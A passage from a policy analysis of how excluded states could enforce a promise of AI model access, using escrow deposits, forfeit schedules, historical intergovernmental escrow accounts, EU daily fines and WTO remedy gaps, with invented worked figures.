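Mutual hostages discourage wrongful seizure because the victim can retaliate, but the same threat also discourages rightful seizure. An excluded state that takes the incumbent's deposit after a missed delivery risks losing its own in retaliation, unless a third party holds both.

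### How large the forfeit has to be

The binding condition leads directly to a condition for delay. Let *g* be what the incumbent gains from a month's delay, *f* the sum it forfeits for that month, and *q* the probability that someone enforces the forfeit. A month of stalling then earns the incumbent *g* − *qf* on average, so stalling stops paying when

*qf* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *f* ≥ *g*/*q*.

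Suppose, again with invented figures, that a month's delay is worth $2 billion to the incumbent and the chance of enforcement is one half. The forfeit then has to be $4 billion a month, so a deposit covering 24 months has to be $96 billion. A deposit of only $4 billion would be gone after the first enforced month, and the incumbent could stall for the rest of the two years at no further cost.

| Chance of enforcement | Forfeit per month ($bn) | Deposit for 24 months ($bn) |
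|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 53 |
| 50% | 4 | 96 |
| 25% | 8 | 192 |
| 10% | 20 | 480 |

Raising the chance of enforcement from 50% to 90% would save the incumbent $43 billion in deposits, so an incumbent that intends to deliver should want a strict enforcer.

The formula assumes that whether the enforcer acts in one month is independent of whether it acted in earlier months, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose the enforcer is equally likely to be firm, and act every month, or weak, and never act. The incumbent can find out which by stalling for one month. If the enforcer is firm, the incumbent loses $2 billion on balance and then delivers. If the enforcer is weak, the incumbent stalls for the full 24 months and gains $48 billion. Testing the enforcer this way earns the incumbent $23 billion on average, even though *qf* equals *g*. The forfeit for the first month would have to be $50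 billion to eliminate that average gain.

A forfeit that large may be harder to enforce. Schelling recommends splitting a threat into a series of small ones, because the threatener then has a reason to carry out the first few as a lesson. A tribunal that would hesitate to take $50 billion over a few weeks' delay might be willing to take $4 billion, which would show the incumbent what to expect next month.

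### Hostages given and hostages taken

So far the incumbent has offered the hostage. Williamson reserves "commitment" for moves that support an exchange and uses "threat" for moves made in rivalry. When a party gives a hostage willingly, both sides can agree beforehand on what it is worth and when it would be forfeited, and the offer may be a sign of good faith. Germany's hold on French territory had clear terms, but it was not evidence of French intentions because Germany had taken the territory by force.

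An excluded state might likewise seize a foreign company's property after a missed delivery. The threat of seizure could deter some stalling, but the incumbent may retaliate, and companies that foresee this will keep their property elsewhere.

A hostage can still be given, rather than taken, when the giver is under pressure. Williamson describes franchise chains that make franchisees rent the land under their shops on short leases. Franchisees who let standards slip can lose the lease and whatever they have spent on the site. Williamson argues that franchisees might have chosen this rule themselves, even though it looks like a strong company imposing on weak ones, because one bad shop drives customers away from all the others. A fair test for an AI agreement is whether the incumbent is better off with the agreement and the hostage than with neither.

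### What the condition takes for granted

The condition assumes that everyone can recognise a breach. Schelling notes that many promises, such as a country's promise to increase exports "as much as possible", can't be measured against any standard. The parties must then tie the penalty to something they can observe, even if it isn't quite what they care about. The penalty must also be observable. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had not yet set the basic allotments, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling reports that the plan lacked credibility for this reason.

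The condition also requires a neutral holder that neither side can bribe or intimidate and that gains nothing by wrongly seizing the hostage. Such a holder may be hard to find when the dispute is between a great power and a smaller state. If the incumbent can pressure the holder, *q* falls and the deposit must be larger to compensate.

Lastly, *g*, the gain from delay, has to stay constant. If it compounds, a forfeit of $4 billion a month that is large enough at signing will eventually be too small.

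## Deposits held in escrow and forfeited on delay

Money is probably the easiest hostage for a government to give, because it divides easily. In an escrow arrangement, the incumbent hands the money to a third party, which releases it only on agreed conditions. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists the loss of such a deposit among the consequences that governments could agree on in advance. Nobody has tried escrow deposits for AI access, but economists have modelled deposits for climate treaties and tested them in the laboratory. Governments have also several times left large sums with a third party while one of them still had a promise to keep.

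### From payment to release

Suppose an incumbent promises several governments two years' access to a certain class of model, starting on 1 March. It should pay the deposit before the governments halt any training runs, because afterwards it would have less reason to pay. The escrow holder invests the money safely. Shortly before 1 March, inspectors accepted by both sides check whether the access works as agreed. If they certify it, the incumbent starts to get its money back. If they don't, the holder pays out one month's forfeit, and another for each further month until access arrives or the money runs out.

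The parties have to decide who receives forfeited deposits. Splitting each deposit between the excluded states and a charity would partly compensate those states and give them less reason to contrive a default than if they received all of it.

The parties also need a rule for disagreements. If the holder can pay only with both sides' consent, the incumbent can stall a second time by withholding its consent. If the holder must instead pay on 1 March unless it has received a certificate, the incumbent loses money by doing nothing.

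Patell and Guest classify escrow as a "reducible" cost, meaning one that a state pays up front and can later recover by behaving in a certain way. They think a deposit has advantages over staking one's reputation because it works even if voters at home don't mind a broken promise to foreigners, and even if other countries have lost the power to retaliate. They admit that escrow is well outside what governments normally do.

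### Deposits in models of climate treaties

Every country benefits when any country cuts its emissions, but each pays for its own cuts, so each would prefer that the others make them. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a two-stage remedy. Each country first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any country refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and each country decides for itself how much to contribute. If all of them pay, each gets its deposit back only after making its full agreed contribution.

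An earlier version, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), gives the size of the deposit. Country *i* pays *a*ᵢ for each unit it contributes and gains *b*ᵢ from each unit that anyone contributes. Since *a*ᵢ is larger than *b*ᵢ, no country contributes on its own. A country that contributes nothing instead of its agreed share *c*ᵢ saves *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ but loses benefits of *b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. The deposit *d*ᵢ has to exceed the difference:

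*d*ᵢ > (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ.

In an invented example, five identical countries each agree to cut 10 units of emissions. Each unit costs the country that cuts it $1 billion and is worth $0.4 billion to each of the five. If all of them comply, each gets $20 billion in benefits for $10 billion in costs, a net gain of $10 billion. A country that cheats while the rest comply gains $16 billion and spends nothing, which leaves it $6 billion better off than if it had complied. Any deposit above $6 billion therefore removes the temptation to cheat.

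Keeping a deposit is easier than collecting a fine, because the country has already handed over the money and the holder only has to refuse to return it. Gerber and Wichardt add that the burden of proof can fall on the depositor. A country that wants its deposit back can reasonably be asked to show that it kept the rules, whereas a court has to establish a violation before it fines a country.

The model also has an outcome in which nobody pays. If a country expects at least two others to refuse, its deposit makes no difference, because the institution will return it anyway, so a cautious country might as well pay. But if the institution keeps a small fee from each deposit, a country that expects the others to refuse will refuse too. With such a fee, the only stable outcomes are that everyone pays or that nobody does.

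A large deposit can also be hard to fund, because each country in the example must find $10 billion for its emission cuts while more than $6 billion is held in the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest working in steps. If the countries cut one unit a year for ten years, a deposit of a little over $0.6 billion is enough, and each country can reuse the money every year. An incumbent could similarly promise access one year at a time, but the excluded states would then have to limit their sacrifice to what one year's access is worth.

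In *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012), Jon Hovi and colleagues designed a deposit system for an actual treaty. They were responding to the Kyoto Protocol, whose penalties were not legally binding and could be ignored without consequence. Under their plan, each country would deposit a significant sum when it ratified the treaty and add more every year until the period for cutting emissions began. At the end of that period, countries that had met their targets would get everything back, and the others would lose part or all of their deposits. Hovi and colleagues recommend a deposit at least equal to the full cost of a country's cuts, which would be $10 billion in the example. This is more than Gerber and Wichardt require, because their formula subtracts what a cheating country loses by not making its own cuts.

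A deposit above the minimum can still deter violations when monitoring is weak. Any penalty between sovereign states has to be large enough to deter, and someone has to be willing to impose it (McEvoy 2013, *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*). A deposit makes the second condition easier to meet because the holder already has the money. To meet the first, the $6 billion minimum in the example would have to double to $12 billion if inspectors missed half of all violations.

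### The laboratory test

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in laboratory experiments. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members chose how much to contribute, and those who kept their commitment got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone got their money back at once and played an ordinary game with no agreement.

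When the agreement required everyone to join, the groups earned almost as much as they could. Deposits were far less effective, and in some cases disruptive, when it required only some members to join.

The five-country example suggests why. If the treaty needs all five countries to join, a country that stays out prevents the treaty and gains nothing. If it needs only four, a country that stays out while the rest go ahead gains $16 billion, compared with $10 billion if it joins. Deposits bind only countries that have already joined, so they don't give any country a reason to join.

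This is fairly encouraging for AI, where the depositors would be the one or two countries that host most frontier developers. Excluded states could refuse any restrictions until both the United States and China had paid, so that neither could leave the risk to the other. But either country could block the agreement by refusing to pay. The experiments are also weak evidence about stalling, because participants either contributed or didn't, and nobody gained a strategic lead by contributing late.

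Hovi's team concluded that strict enforcement of a climate treaty was not politically feasible (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues 2014, *Effective climate agreement not likely*). Climate talks run on consensus, so countries that expect to face penalties can veto the penalties. At the time, Hovi counted the United States as a supporter of strong enforcement, because it usually complies with the agreements it joins and wants assurance that others will too, and China as an opponent on principle. The United States might be less keen on enforcement in an access agreement, where it would be the one paying the deposit.

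### Four accounts between governments

In each of the four accounts below, a third party controlled one government's money while a promise was outstanding. None of the accounts was set up to guarantee access to technology, and only some were deposits in the strict sense.

| Account | Whose money | Holder | Condition for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Account, 1981 | Iran's, $1 billion at first | Algeria's central bank, through a Dutch bank | A tribunal award against Iran |
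| Lockerbie settlement, 2003 | Libya's, $2.7 billion | Bank for International Settlements, Switzerland | The lifting of sanctions on Libya |
| Chad oil account, from 2003 | Chad's royalties and dividends | Citibank, London | Spending in line with Chad's 1999 oil law |
| Qatar accounts, 2023 | Iran's, about $6 billion | Banks in Qatar | Purchases of food, medicine and other permitted goods |

The United States froze Iran's assets in November 1979, after militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran. The two governments didn't trust each other enough to negotiate directly, so Algeria mediated. Under the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, the United States moved nearly $8 billion of the frozen money into an escrow account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. The Algerian central bank could release the money once Algeria had certified that the 52 remaining hostages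 had left Iran, which they did on 20 January. About $2.9 billion went straight to Iran, and the rest went to repay or secure its bank loans.

This exchange could be completed within hours, but a new tribunal in The Hague would need many years to resolve American companies' claims against Iran. The accords therefore created the Security Account to guarantee payment. Half of a further transfer of Iranian assets went into the account until it held $1 billion. Iran had to top it up promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran would get back what was left only when the tribunal's president certified that it had paid every award.

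Iran topped up the account for about a decade. In November 1992 the balance fell below $500 million and stayed there. The United States complained to the tribunal the following year. In December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach since late 1992, but did not order it to pay.

The account still largely worked as a guarantee, since it paid American claimants more than $2 billion. But the money Iran had already deposited was far more reliable than its promise to deposit more. The yearly payments in Hovi's scheme have the same weakness. One remedy would be to treat a missed deposit as a default that forfeits part of the existing balance.

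In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million to the family of each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. It put the money into escrow, to be released in three instalments. Each family would receive $4 million when the United Nations lifted its sanctions on Libya, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and the last $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. If the United States did neither within eight months, each family would get only $1 million more and Libya would take back the rest.

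The United Nations lifted its sanctions that September. The United States missed the original deadline of May 2004, and Libya agreed to extend it. President George W. Bush ended most of the remaining sanctions in September 2004 but kept Libya on the terrorism list, partly because of allegations that Libyan agents had plotted to kill Saudi Arabia's crown prince. When the last extension ran out in early 2005, Libya withdrew the remaining money, about $540 million. The United States took Libya off the list in 2006. The families got their last instalment only in 2008, under a new agreement between the two governments.

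Libya, which was waiting for the promised benefit, put up the money, but the people who stood to lose from a delay by the United States were American citizens. That gave them a strong reason to press Washington to act. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because Libya also gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, which probably mattered more.

Excluded states could copy the arrangement by paying for access in advance into escrow, with the money going to the developer only if the models arrive on time. The developer would then have a reason to lobby its government against delay. But in June 2026 Anthropic already wanted to restore foreign access, and a government that expected a real military advantage from delay would be unlikely to give it up to protect a company's sales.

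**Chad's oil account.** The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad to the coast of Cameroon on condition that Chad spend most of the proceeds on reducing poverty. Chad wrote this condition into law in 1999. Its royalties and dividends went first to an account in London. A tenth was for future generations, and most of the rest was for priorities such as health and education.

In December 2005, two years after the first exports, Chad's parliament rewrote the law to abolish the fund for future generations, double the share for general spending to 30% and add security to the list of priorities. Within days, on 6 January 2006, the World Bank suspended $124 million of its own payments to Chad, which also froze the London account.

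The trigger worked quickly, but in April Chad, which was fighting rebels, threatened to stop producing oil unless it got its money. By the end of that month the World Bank had agreed to an interim deal that released funds. A fuller agreement in July committed Chad to spend 70% of its budget on priority programmes. In 2008 the World Bank concluded that Chad was not keeping to this agreement either. Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed for the project, and the World Bank withdrew.

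Chad could change the law that governed its spending, and it controlled something other people needed. An AI incumbent would have both advantages. An escrow agreement can deal with the first by putting the rules in a contract governed by another country's law. The second is harder to deal with, because an incumbent whose deposit is at risk can threaten to withhold the next model as well.

**The Qatar accounts.** American sanctions had kept about $6 billion that South Korea owed Iran for oil stuck in Korean banks since 2019. In September 2023 the United States let the money move to Qatar, where Iran could use it only for humanitarian goods. When the money arrived on 18 September, Iran released five Americans and the United States released five Iranians.

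On 7 October Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. Five days later, the US deputy Treasury secretary told members of Congress that the United States and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for now. Officials said Iran had not yet spent any of it.

The United States held up the money without confiscating it or formally cancelling the arrangement, and many people would find its grounds for doing so persuasive. But Iran had already released its prisoners, and the agreement gave it no way to make Qatar, which held the money, pay. Qatar had little reason to side with Iran, because it hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East and its banks depend on access to dollars.

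### Sovereign immunity

A government can often refuse to pay a fine because sovereign immunity prevents other countries' courts from judging it or seizing its property, except in limited cases. Property used for government purposes has strong protection, and central bank reserves have some of the strongest. In the United States, for example, a creditor generally can't seize a foreign central bank's own funds unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived immunity.

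An incumbent could waive its immunity in the access agreement. The waiver should cover both the lawsuit and the seizure of the money, since many legal systems require separate consent to each. It should also identify the account. The United Nations convention on state immunity, which many states have not joined, allows seizure of property that a state has earmarked to satisfy the claim, and a deposit is a clear example.

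It is better still for the incumbent to transfer ownership of the money to the holder. The holder can then pay out without a court order, and the incumbent must go to court to stop it. The holder's immunity may then protect the deposit. When holders of Argentina's defaulted bonds tried to seize Argentine money at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, Switzerland's highest court ruled in 2010 that the bank was immune. That immunity would shelter an escrow account there from an incumbent's other creditors, and probably from the incumbent.

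Immunity lasts only as long as the country holding the money respects it. In 2012 the US Congress passed a law that made about $1.75 billion of bonds belonging to Iran's central bank available to victims of terrorism, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2016. Iran went to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2023 that it had no jurisdiction over the central bank's claim. A legislature that can strip a foreign state of its immunity could also order a local bank to return its own government's deposit, so neither the United States nor China should keep its deposit at home.

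### Choosing the holder

Distance alone does not protect an escrow holder from pressure. The money in Qatar was thousands of miles from Washington, and an American request still stopped the payments. Algeria did better in 1981, perhaps because both sides needed it to succeed and it only had to confirm that 52 people had left the country. A holder that has to decide whether a safety concern justifies a delay will face far more pressure.

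It would help if the tribunal or inspectors ruled on the delay and the holder carried out the ruling without discretion. The holder could then truthfully tell an angry incumbent that it had no choice. A commercial bank might be an adequate holder, as Citibank was when it froze Chad's account, but it would have a lot of business at stake in the incumbent's home market.

The choice of asset also affects the holder's independence. International payments in dollars usually pass through American banks, which lets the US government block them. A deposit in euros, or in gold that stays in the holder's own vault, would be less exposed. Schelling's advice to bet with many people instead of one also applies. If five institutions in different countries each held a fifth of an American deposit, Washington would have to pressure all five to save all of it, and the excluded states would lose less if one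 institution gave in.

### When the deposit goes back

Patell and Guest consider escrow for a different kind of promise than access to AI. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that, if AI gave it overwhelming power, it would not use that power to threaten their survival. With escrow, the United States would place money or other assets with a third party and lose them if it broke the promise.

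Nobody knows when the holder should return the assets. If the date is fixed, an aggressive government can behave well until then, collect its assets and then attack. Tying the return to a stage of AI development has the same flaw, and the United States may get its deposit back just as it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. A permanent promise seems to need a permanent deposit, which few governments would agree to.

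Patell and Guest suggest two ways round this. The United States could deposit assets that it can keep using, such as AI chips in another country that it operates remotely, so that it can tolerate leaving them there indefinitely. Alternatively, the assets could be returned well after the United States reaches a certain level of AI. This would give its rivals a limited period of relative safety in which to negotiate a new international order or catch up.

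An access deal looks easier because access has a delivery date. If the incumbent promises something it can't take back, such as a copy of a model's weights, the holder can return the deposit once inspectors have confirmed delivery. But if the incumbent promises API access and gets its whole deposit back when the service starts, it could cut the service off the next day.

The holder could instead return the deposit gradually, because the incumbent has less left to gain from breaking its promise as each month passes. In the earlier example, withholding access is worth $2 billion a month to the incumbent and the chance of enforcement is one half, so a promise of 24 months' access needs a deposit of $96 billion. If the holder returns $4 billion after each month of uninterrupted service, $24 billion remains after 18 months. An incumbent that then cuts off access for the last six months gains $12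 billion and can expect to lose $12 billion.

This schedule fails if withholding access is worth more in later months than in earlier ones. If it were worth $4 billion a month for the last six months, $48 billion would have to remain in escrow when those months began, so the holder should return less at the start and more at the end.

It also fails if the excluded states' restrictions outlast the deposit. After the 24 months, the incumbent has its money back, but the excluded states may still be banned from large training runs. Even if the ban ends on the same day, they will need time to replace the researchers they lost and build the data centres they lack. Until they have done so, the incumbent can end access and benefit from its lead. Patell and Guest's waiting period suits this problem, so the holder should keep a substantial part of the deposit until the excluded states have had time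 to rebuild what they gave up.

But many proposed restrictions have no end date, so the deposit would again have to last forever. The parties could avoid this with overlapping deposits. The incumbent would have to pay for the next two years of access well before the current deposit ran out. If it didn't, the excluded states would be free to start rebuilding while the old deposit still protected their access. Iran's failure to top up the Security Account shows that an incumbent might well miss such a payment. But the missed payment would at least serve as a warning, and the excluded states could act on it without waiting for a tribunal.

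AI could make a government so much richer that even a well-timed deposit became trivial to it, or the government might take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest also think it is currently very unlikely that the United States would give up so much control over its own assets. They were considering a deposit meant to deter a government from trying to dominate the world. A deposit meant to deter a few months' delay could be much smaller, but $96 billion is still more than twice the yearly climate contribution that the United States failed to make.

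## Penalties that rise with each month of delay

The size of a deposit determines how much an incumbent can lose, but the parties must also decide how fast it loses the money. A construction contract, for example, usually sets a sum that the builder owes for each week of delay, which the client can deduct from the bill without proving what the delay cost. Lawyers call this liquidated damages, meaning compensation for breach or delay that the parties fix in the contract beforehand.

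An excluded state would struggle to prove its loss from a late model, because the loss depends on what its companies and researchers would have done with the model. With liquidated damages, it would only have to prove that the model was late.

### What courts will enforce

Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a sum that they consider a punishment. English courts used to ask whether the sum was a "genuine pre-estimate of loss" or a deterrent, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties* (2015). The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis* (2015).

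Mr Makdessi sold Cavendish a controlling stake in the largest advertising group in the Middle East and promised not to compete with it. He broke that promise, so under the contract he lost the last two instalments of the price, and Cavendish could make him sell his remaining shares cheaply. Mr Beavis overstayed the two-hour parking limit at a retail park by almost an hour, and the operator charged him £85. Both men argued that the terms were unenforceable penalties, and both lost.

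Under the new test, a term is a penalty if it harms the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation. The landowners, for example, wanted drivers to leave so that other shoppers could park. An excluded state that has halted its own training runs in return for access has a much stronger interest in getting that access than the landowners had in freeing up parking spaces.

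The rule also applies to forfeited deposits, so an escrow contract under English law would have to pass this test, and it probably would. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) notes that the court presumes properly advised parties of comparable bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. A superpower and a small state don't have comparable power, but the superpower would be the one paying, and a court would have little reason to protect it from terms it had accepted. A penalty that grew into the trillions would be less likely to pass.

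### Flat, linear and doubling schedules

The incumbent in the earlier example gains $2 billion from each month of delay and has an even chance of having to pay. A flat penalty is a single payment for missing the date. A linear penalty adds the same amount every month, and a doubling penalty charges twice as much each month as the month before. The table shows the incumbent's average total gain or loss in billions of dollars.

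| Delay | Flat: $12bn once | Linear: $4bn a month | Linear: $3bn a month | Doubling from $1bn | Doubling, capped at $31bn in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −4 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 6 months | +6 | 0 | +3 | −19.5 | −3.5 |
| 12 months | +18 | 0 | +6 | −2,023.5 | +8.5 |

The flat penalty deters short delays but not long ones, because an incumbent that has already missed the date has no reason to hurry. The linear penalty works only if the parties have estimated the gain from delay correctly. If they set the monthly penalty at $3 billion instead of $4 billion, the incumbent profits from every additional month of delay.

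A doubling penalty depends much less on an accurate estimate of what delay is worth. If delay turned out to be worth $4 billion a month, the $4 billion linear penalty would never deter it, while the doubling penalty would take only one month longer to do so. But the incumbent profits from the first two months of delay, which is a long time when one model can replace another within three. The charges also soon become absurdly large, with the twelfth month alone costing over $2 trillion.

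A more practical schedule would start at $4 billion and rise as fast as the gain from delay is likely to grow. If that gain compounds at 10% a month, it reaches about $5.7 billion in the twelfth month, so the penalty for that month has to be about $11.4 billion. The twelve monthly penalties add up to about $86 billion, compared with $48 billion on the linear schedule.

Every schedule has a cap in practice, because the deposit eventually runs out even if the parties set no limit. In the last column of the table, the penalties reach the cap after five months. The incumbent then earns $2 billion from each further month without further penalty, and by the eighth month its gains exceed its total penalties. Changing the schedule doesn't solve this, because deterring a 24-month delay takes the same total penalty however the parties spread it. Construction contracts often cap liquidated damages at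 5% or 10% of the price, and the client can often cancel once the cap is reached. An excluded state would likewise need another remedy at that point, such as release from its restrictions.

### Daily fines on EU members

Members of the European Union have accepted penalties that run by the day. Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Court of Justice can fine a member that fails to comply with an earlier ruling. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes an amount and the Court decides. The fine can include a lump sum for the time already lost and a payment for each further day. The Commission calculates the daily payment as follows:

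daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × *n*

The flat rate is €3,560, according to the European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026). Seriousness ranges from 1 to 20. Duration ranges from 1 to 3, depending on how long the breach had lasted when the Commission decided to go to court. The factor *n*, which represents ability to pay, is the country's gross domestic product (GDP) divided by the average for all members. The Commission also gave population some weight until the Court ruled that a large population does not necessarily make a country better able to pay.

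| Country | *n* | Daily penalty, seriousness 10 and duration 2 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.49 | €462,088 | €1,386,264 |
| Poland | 1.27 | €90,424 | €271,272 |
| Hungary | 0.31 | €22,072 | €66,216 |

The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions* (2025) says the penalty must be higher than the benefit a country gets from the breach. But the formula doesn't measure that benefit, so an access agreement could not simply copy the formula. The *n* factor is more useful because it raises the penalty as a country gets richer, although the 2026 factors rely on GDP from 2024. Despite its name, the duration factor does not make the daily penalty rise after the case has gone to court, so the total grows by the same amount each day.

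The Court can depart from the formula, as it did with Hungary. In December 2020 it ruled that Hungary was unlawfully restricting access to asylum, and Hungary did not comply. The Commission asked for a penalty of about €16,400 a day, but in June 2024 the Court imposed €1 million a day, about sixty times as much, plus a lump sum of €200 million. A year later Hungary still had not complied, and the daily penalties alone had reached €365 million.

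The Court imposed its best-known fines on Poland, by contrast, while the cases were still pending, using its power to order interim measures. In May 2021 it told Poland to stop mining at Turów, a coal mine whose effect on groundwater worried the neighbouring Czech Republic. Poland kept mining, and that September the Court set a fine of €500,000 a day. By the time the two governments settled the following February, Poland owed €68.5 million and had not stopped mining.

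In October 2021 the Court also fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary system for judges. Poland abolished the disciplinary chamber in 2022 but left other parts of the system in place, so in April 2023 the Court halved the fine. By the final judgment in June, Poland owed more than €550 million. A smaller threat had worked better in 2017, when Poland largely stopped logging in the ancient Białowieża forest after the Court warned that it would pay at least €100,000 a day if it continued.

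The EU is unusually good at collecting fines from states, while some fines set by other courts have never been collected. When Poland refused to pay, the Commission deducted the money from EU funds that Poland was due to receive. Poland challenged the deductions for Turów, arguing that its settlement had cancelled the fine, and lost in the EU's General Court in 2024. The Commission has also used deductions against Hungary. An excluded state that was paying for access in instalments could similarly subtract each month's penalty from the next bill.

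These fines are too small to copy directly, though. A fine of €1 million a day comes to about €30 million a month, which is less than 2% of what delay is worth to the incumbent in the example.

### AstraZeneca's late vaccines

Late vaccine deliveries during the pandemic are a closer parallel to delayed access to an AI model, because vaccine doses and models are both worth most when they are new and scarce. In August 2020 AstraZeneca agreed to use its "best reasonable efforts" to supply the EU with 300 million doses. It had delivered only about 30 million by the end of March 2021, and the European Commission sued the company in Brussels.

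On 18 June a judge ordered AstraZeneca to supply another 50 million doses in three batches by 27 September, or pay €10 for each missing dose. That was more than five times the €1.78 a dose the EU was paying, according to a price list that a Belgian minister had briefly posted online. The judge also found that the company should have used its British factories to supply the EU. AstraZeneca had given Britain priority at those factories, much as an incumbent might serve its own users first.

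The Commission had asked for €10 per dose for each day of delay, which would have kept pressure on AstraZeneca after each missed deadline, but the judge set a flat penalty. It also added little pressure, because AstraZeneca could easily comply. The order counted doses delivered since the start of April, and the company had already supplied about 40 million of the 50 million required. Both sides claimed victory. In September they settled, agreeing on a new timetable with capped price reductions for late doses.

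### Delay while the case goes on

The judges in the Polish and AstraZeneca cases could act before the final judgment, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) has no such power. A government harmed by a breach of WTO rules may retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, only after the dispute process has ended, and only for harm that is still going on. So a government that breaks the rules for years and complies at the end faces no penalty.

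Brewster (2011), in *The Remedy Gap*, measured how long this free period had become. Under the rules, a case with an appeal should take about a year. The average was 16.7 months in 1995–1999 and 24.9 months in 2005–2009. Governments had also learned to request a further hearing on whether they had complied, which took another 16.2 months if it was also appealed. A dispute over American cotton subsidies lasted six and a half years before Brazil got permission to retaliate. Brewster accepts that many governments litigate in good faith, but the option to delay still gets them better settlements.

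The gap has widened since 2019, when the WTO's appeal body stopped functioning. A government that loses can now prevent a final ruling by appealing. *The Unilateralization of Trade Governance* (2022) describes how the EU and Brazil have changed their laws so that they can retaliate without that ruling.

*Re-Assessing WTO Remedies* (Vidigal 2013) defends the forward-only approach on the grounds that its purpose is to get governments to comply after a breach, not to deter breaches. This makes more sense for a tariff, which does no further damage once it is removed, than for a promised model, which may be obsolete by the time of the ruling. *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal 2025) reports that forward-only remedies now appear in virtually every trade agreement, so negotiators who borrow a standard dispute chapter would leave past delay unpenalized. If delay were worth $2 billion a month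 to an incumbent, litigating for 25 months would gain it $50 billion.

One remedy is to make the loser's penalty cover the whole period, but Brewster doubts that this would be enough, because governments have short time horizons and may expect a successor to bear the penalty. Brewster prefers preliminary injunctions. Early in the case, the panel would judge whether the complaint was likely to succeed. If so, it would give the accused government a reasonable time to comply and then allow retaliation, adjusted to how strong the complaint looked. In an access agreement, the escrow holder could set aside each month's forfeit from the missed date and return it, with interest, if the incumbent won.

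### When a fine becomes a price

Hungary's response to its fine suggests that a government can treat a daily penalty as a running cost. A well-known experiment found that a fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait if they didn't. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine after week 16. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

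| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. Once there was a fine, parents took paying 10 shekels to be the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended. Many readers prefer a moral explanation, in which parents stopped feeling guilty once they were paying. The data don't show which is right.

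The fine was also small compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour or a parking fine of 75 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that a very large fine would probably have worked.

A French town got the opposite result when it fined late parents. In 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began charging them €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on income, and warned that it might exclude repeat offenders. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. They extrapolated the first figure from 11 of the 32 centres and had no control group. Still, late pick-ups at those 11 centres fell from 271 in the first five months of 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013. Deschamps and Pénin credit the scaled fine, the threat of exclusion and the town's year of consultation with parents and staff.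 Respondents to online surveys that described a day-care centre like those in Haifa also said a fine would make them less likely to be late.

Evidence from organisations is more relevant to governments than evidence from parents. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* examined Norwegian care institutions whose owners could be fined if patients stayed in hospital too long while waiting for a place. The delays became shorter when a change in hospital districts moved some institutions away from a hospital that used fines. So the effect does not seem limited to parents' guilt.

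An incumbent that stalls without any agreed penalty has to worry about how others will react. If the agreement charges it $1 billion a month, it may conclude that the payment is the only consequence. The penalty should therefore be large enough to deter on its own. The agreement should also state that paying does not end the duty to deliver, and could leave a further response open, as Asnières did with exclusion.

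### Penalties and unsafe releases

Suppose the penalty is large enough, and a week before delivery the developer discovers that the model will help users make a biological weapon and that a fix will take six months. If enforcement is certain, the delay costs the incumbent $24 billion on the $4 billion linear schedule and $63 billion on the schedule that doubles from $1 billion. Suppose also that releasing the model on time would do $100 billion of damage on average, but only $10 billion of it in the incumbent's own country. A government that counted only its own losses would release the model, because either penalty is larger than the $10 billion of damage at home.

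Rising penalties make this worse, because they are largest for long delays, and the most serious flaws may well take longest to fix. They can also discourage developers from looking for flaws, since a developer that skips a test can deliver on time and truthfully say it knows of no danger.

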